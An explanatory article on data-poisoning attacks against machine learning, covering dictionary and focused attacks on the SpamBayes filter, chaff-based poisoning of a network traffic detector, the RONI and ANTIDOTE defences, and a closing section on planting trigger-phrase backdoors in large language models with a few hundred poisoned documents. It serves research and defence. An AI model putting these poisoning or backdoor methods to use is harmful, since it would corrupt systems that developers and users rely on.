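The group's later theory concerns an attacker who wants the smallest change that will get a blocked input past a trained classifier. Lowd and Meek had studied this problem for linear classifiers, which separate inputs with a flat boundary. Huang, Joseph and colleagues describe an extension to convex-inducing classifiers, in which either the blocked inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The spherical detector is one example of a convex-inducing classifier.

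If the size of a change is measured by adding up the changes to each feature, the attacker can find an evasion close to the smallest possible without mapping the whole boundary, and the number of test inputs grows only polynomially with the number of features. The group proved that no efficient method exists for some other measures. Even a polynomial number may be too many for a spammer, since a filter can have hundreds of thousands of words as features. But a real spammer doesn't need the smallest change and can stop at the first one that is small enough and gets past the filter.

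### Reception

Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, argue that adversarial machine learning began about a decade before 2013, when a study showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep neural network. Many researchers came to the subject after that study. Biggio and Roli begin their history with the work of Dalvi, Lowd and Meek on spam, and credit the 2006 Berkeley paper with a broader view that covered attacks both during and after training. Roli had ties to the Berkeley group and later endorsed their book, but the publication dates support this order of events.

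In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that largely keeps two of the three axes. It separates attacks during training from attacks on a deployed system, and its list of attackers' aims includes availability, integrity and privacy. Specificity is no longer a main axis, though NIST still treats targeted poisoning as a separate category. The attacker's knowledge and capabilities, which the Berkeley group discussed alongside their axes, are now separate headings. NIST also distinguishes predictive from generative systems, and for generative systems it adds the aim of getting around restrictions on a model's output.

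## Experiments on spam filters and network monitors

The Berkeley group tested poisoning attacks on a popular spam filter and on a detector that monitors traffic on large networks. In the group's taxonomy, the attack on the filter was an availability attack, which blocked legitimate mail, and the attack on the detector was an integrity attack, which hid hostile traffic.

### How SpamBayes scores mail

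In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno, Joseph and six colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They chose SpamBayes partly because it relies entirely on machine learning, whereas filters such as SpamAssassin combine a similar learner with other methods.

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0, typical of legitimate mail, and 1, typical of spam. The raw score of a word w is

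P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The filter then moves the scores of words that are rare in the training data towards a preset value, so that one or two messages can't determine a word's score on their own.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes selects up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines them into a score for the whole message. By default, it accepts a message that scores 0.15 or less, labels one above 0.9 as spam, and marks anything in between as "unsure". Nelson and colleagues treat legitimate mail marked unsure as nearly as bad as legitimate mail marked spam, because a user who has to check a folder of doubtful messages gains little from the filter.

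### The dictionary attack

The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. Because the messages are junk, the victim trains the filter on them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of each message but not choose its headers, and that the victim retrained the filter regularly, for instance every week.

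Suppose the filter has trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain all three of the words below. N_S rises from 5,000 to 5,101, and N_S(w) rises by 101 for each word.

| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam messages containing it | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Fairly rare | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
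| Common | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The rare word changes from strong evidence that a message is legitimate to strong evidence that it is spam. The fairly rare word's score moves into the range that the filter ignores, so the word no longer counts in a message's favour. The common word's score barely changes because it also reflects 2,500 earlier messages. Joseph and colleagues explained in 2011 that rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but that any particular one is unlikely to appear in the victim's future mail. Sending a whole dictionary avoids this problem by corrupting them all.

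The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages, which combined email from the energy company Enron with added spam. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues thought most users would get no benefit from the filter at that error rate.

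The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because each attack message was very long. At 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. With 101 messages it contained about half as many, so the attacker still supplied roughly three-quarters of the words the filter learned from. Nelson and colleagues argued that people notice the number of messages more readily than the number of words. That is probably true of someone glancing at an inbox, but a program that checked message length would detect the attack immediately.

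### The focused attack

A second attack aims to keep one particular message from reaching its recipient. For example, a contractor who wants to hide a competitor's bid from a customer might send the customer junk mail containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the competing company, its products and its staff. These messages can be much shorter than a dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using a filter trained on 5,000 others. When the attacker could guess 30% of a target's words and sent 300 messages, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. (Nelson and colleagues describe 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but they are 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker could guess half the words but sent only 100 messages, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Twenty targets are too few for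 precise percentages, but the attack clearly worked with incomplete knowledge. The scores of the guessed words rose sharply, while those of the missed words fell only slightly.

The two attacks are extremes of the same strategy. Including a word in an attack message doesn't change another word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, so extra words never hurt the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include every word he can, while one who knows the exact message he wants to block needs only the words in it.

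### Two defences

The more successful defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message being tested, then compares their mistakes on 50 further messages. It repeats this with five different samples and discards the message if, on average, it adds too many mistakes.

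In a trial with 120 ordinary spam messages and repeated examples of seven kinds of dictionary attack, RONI caught every attack message and rejected none of the ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The gap is clear, but the test was small and Nelson and colleagues called it preliminary. The tiny training sets make attacks easier to detect, since a single bad message has far more influence among 20 messages than among 10,000.

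RONI couldn't tell focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, so it may not visibly harm the older mail that RONI uses for testing.

The other defence adjusted the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure". A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so spam may still score higher. The defence trained a filter on half of the data and used the other half to find thresholds that separated spam from legitimate mail. It never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training set, so a user would still have had to sort the spam by hand.

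### Response from SpamBayes users

The paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, pointed out that a 2004 technical report had described something very similar and that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He wondered how large the messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words the filter learned from each one. He also thought RONI might be worth adding. In the only reply, Van Gasse (2008) reported already doing something like RONI by intuition when training a filter by hand.

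Mason's limit would probably have made the dictionary attack much harder, because the attacker would have had to spread the words over many more messages. It would have helped less against a focused attack, which needs only the words of one message.

His point about real spammers is harder to settle. Joseph and colleagues agreed in 2011 that the known attacks on working filters mostly tried to evade them, either by disguising suspicious words or by adding innocent ones. However, Nelson's dissertation includes four real emails that look like poisoning, though nobody knows what their senders intended. None of them advertises anything, and three are full of rare words that would probably become signs of spam if a filter trained on them.

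### Poisoning a network monitor

Joseph's group next attacked a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) considered an attacker who wants to send such a flood across an internet provider's network undetected. Anukool Lakhina and colleagues had designed the detector, which measures the total traffic on each link. A flood can be hard to see in that total because it mixes with other traffic.

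The detector uses principal component analysis. It treats the traffic on all the links at one moment as a single point, with one coordinate per link. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so most of the variation lies along a few directions. Four directions captured most of the variation on Abilene, a backbone network that connected 12 sites in the United States. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal, subtracts it from each new measurement, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

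The attacker poisons the model by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the route he later plans to flood. He varies the amount so that this route becomes one of the main sources of variation in the network. When the detector retrains, its model of normal variation shifts towards the attacker's route. The later flood then mostly fits the model and leaves only a small remainder.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of information. The weakest added chaff at random times. A better-informed attacker saw the traffic on the link where the chaff entered the network, and added more when that link was busy. The strongest knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which no real attacker could know.

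Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. It missed 28% when the attacker who could see one link raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. When the all-knowing attacker made the same increase, the detector missed 38%. It missed over 90% when he raised traffic by about 30%, although that much extra traffic might well reveal the attack. Even a 28% miss rate is useful to an attacker, since he can try again five minutes later.

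Nelson found that some routes were vulnerable even when the detector was trained on clean data. Floods between Chicago and Los Angeles, for example, were easy to hide. By poisoning the training data, an attacker could usually make the route of his choice vulnerable instead of being limited to these.

### Poisoning slowly

The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding anything it had flagged. Rubinstein and colleagues exploited this routine in a slower attack they named Boiling Frog. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week, and each retrained model accepts slightly more of it. In the group's earlier theory, an attacker could similarly move a simple detector's boundary step by step.

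When chaff raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The detector at first rejected a relatively large share of the chaff in the faster attack, but after about a month the poisoning had reduced that share to around 5%, the same as for the slower attacks. An attacker with only one week needed to raise traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half of all floods.

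### The robust detector

Principal component analysis is easy to poison because it finds the directions with the highest variance. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. In the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, changing the 5 to 100 raises the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, from about 1.6 to 44. The median absolute deviation stays at 1, and an attacker would have to control about half of the data to raise it without limit.

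They combined an existing method for finding directions by this measure with a new rule for setting the alarm threshold, and called the result ANTIDOTE. The new rule was necessary because the old one wrongly assumed that the remainders followed a normal distribution, and with the robust method it would have flagged far too much ordinary traffic.

When chaff increased traffic by 10%, the original detector's balance between missed floods and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all of the 144 routes through the network. On clean data, the two detectors performed about equally well. All of these attacks were designed to inflate variance, which ANTIDOTE does not rely on, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it and designs chaff for it.

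### Recorded data and working systems

The group ran both sets of experiments on recorded data instead of attacking a live system or using a closed testbed such as DETER. This let the researchers train the same program on the same data with and without poison, and be sure that the poison caused the difference in results. The error rates they measured are a less reliable guide to other networks and mailboxes.

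For the network study, the researchers added artificial floods to traffic recorded in 2004, using the same flood size for every route. They focused on two weeks in August when the original detector missed the fewest floods, so the 3.67% reflects its best performance. False alarms were harder to measure because nobody knew which unusual traffic in the recording came from real attacks, so the researchers had to estimate what normal traffic looked like and count alarms against that estimate.

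The test of the slow attack was less realistic. Abilene's traffic changed so much over the six months of recordings that the original detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore generated several weeks of artificial traffic with a stable pattern, based on one real week. They argued that this was an easy case for the detector, so its failure was strong evidence of a flaw. That seems right, but the three-week timetable may not carry over to a network whose traffic keeps changing. The detector's inconsistency on the real recordings also suggests that it would have needed work even if nobody had attacked it.

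Recorded data can't show how people would react to an attack. A network operator might investigate the extra traffic, and an email user might delete a message containing 90,000 unrelated words before the filter learned from it. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left out that possibility.

### Later findings on language models

The spam study measured an attacker's strength by the share of training messages he controlled. By that measure, poisoning looks impractical for large language models, which train on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. The largest model in a 2025 study trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), so an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to control even 0.1% of the training data.

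That study came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would make a model produce gibberish only when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase.

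One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for any model, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model, and found that the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

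The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give their models before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also cautioned that the result might not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviours.

The SpamBayes formula suggests why the number of documents can matter more than their share. If the mailbox in the earlier example were ten times larger, with the rare word equally common in legitimate mail, the same 101 attack messages would raise the word's score to only 0.50 instead of 0.91. But a word that never appears in legitimate mail would get a raw score of 1 whatever the mailbox's size. A rare trigger phrase is like that second word because hardly any clean text counteracts what the model learns about it. Language models are far more complicated than SpamBayes,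 so this is only a likely explanation.

Attacks without a rare trigger do seem to depend on the poisoned share of the training data. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to change a model's general attitude towards a person or institution, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how poison affects a model's ability to predict ordinary text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that changed with the model's size and length of training. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies in order to measure overall damage.

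*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar effect from material planted in public discussions. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time when its training data were clean. That rose to 58.3% when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and to 73.9% at 0.1%. After further training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

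More complicated backdoors may also need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers models that carry out tasks as agents instead of only answering questions. When 0.1% of the training data were poisoned, the trigger still worked on 20% of test prompts after all later training, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. Each result comes from a single training run. The number of poisoned documents fell along with their share of the data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.
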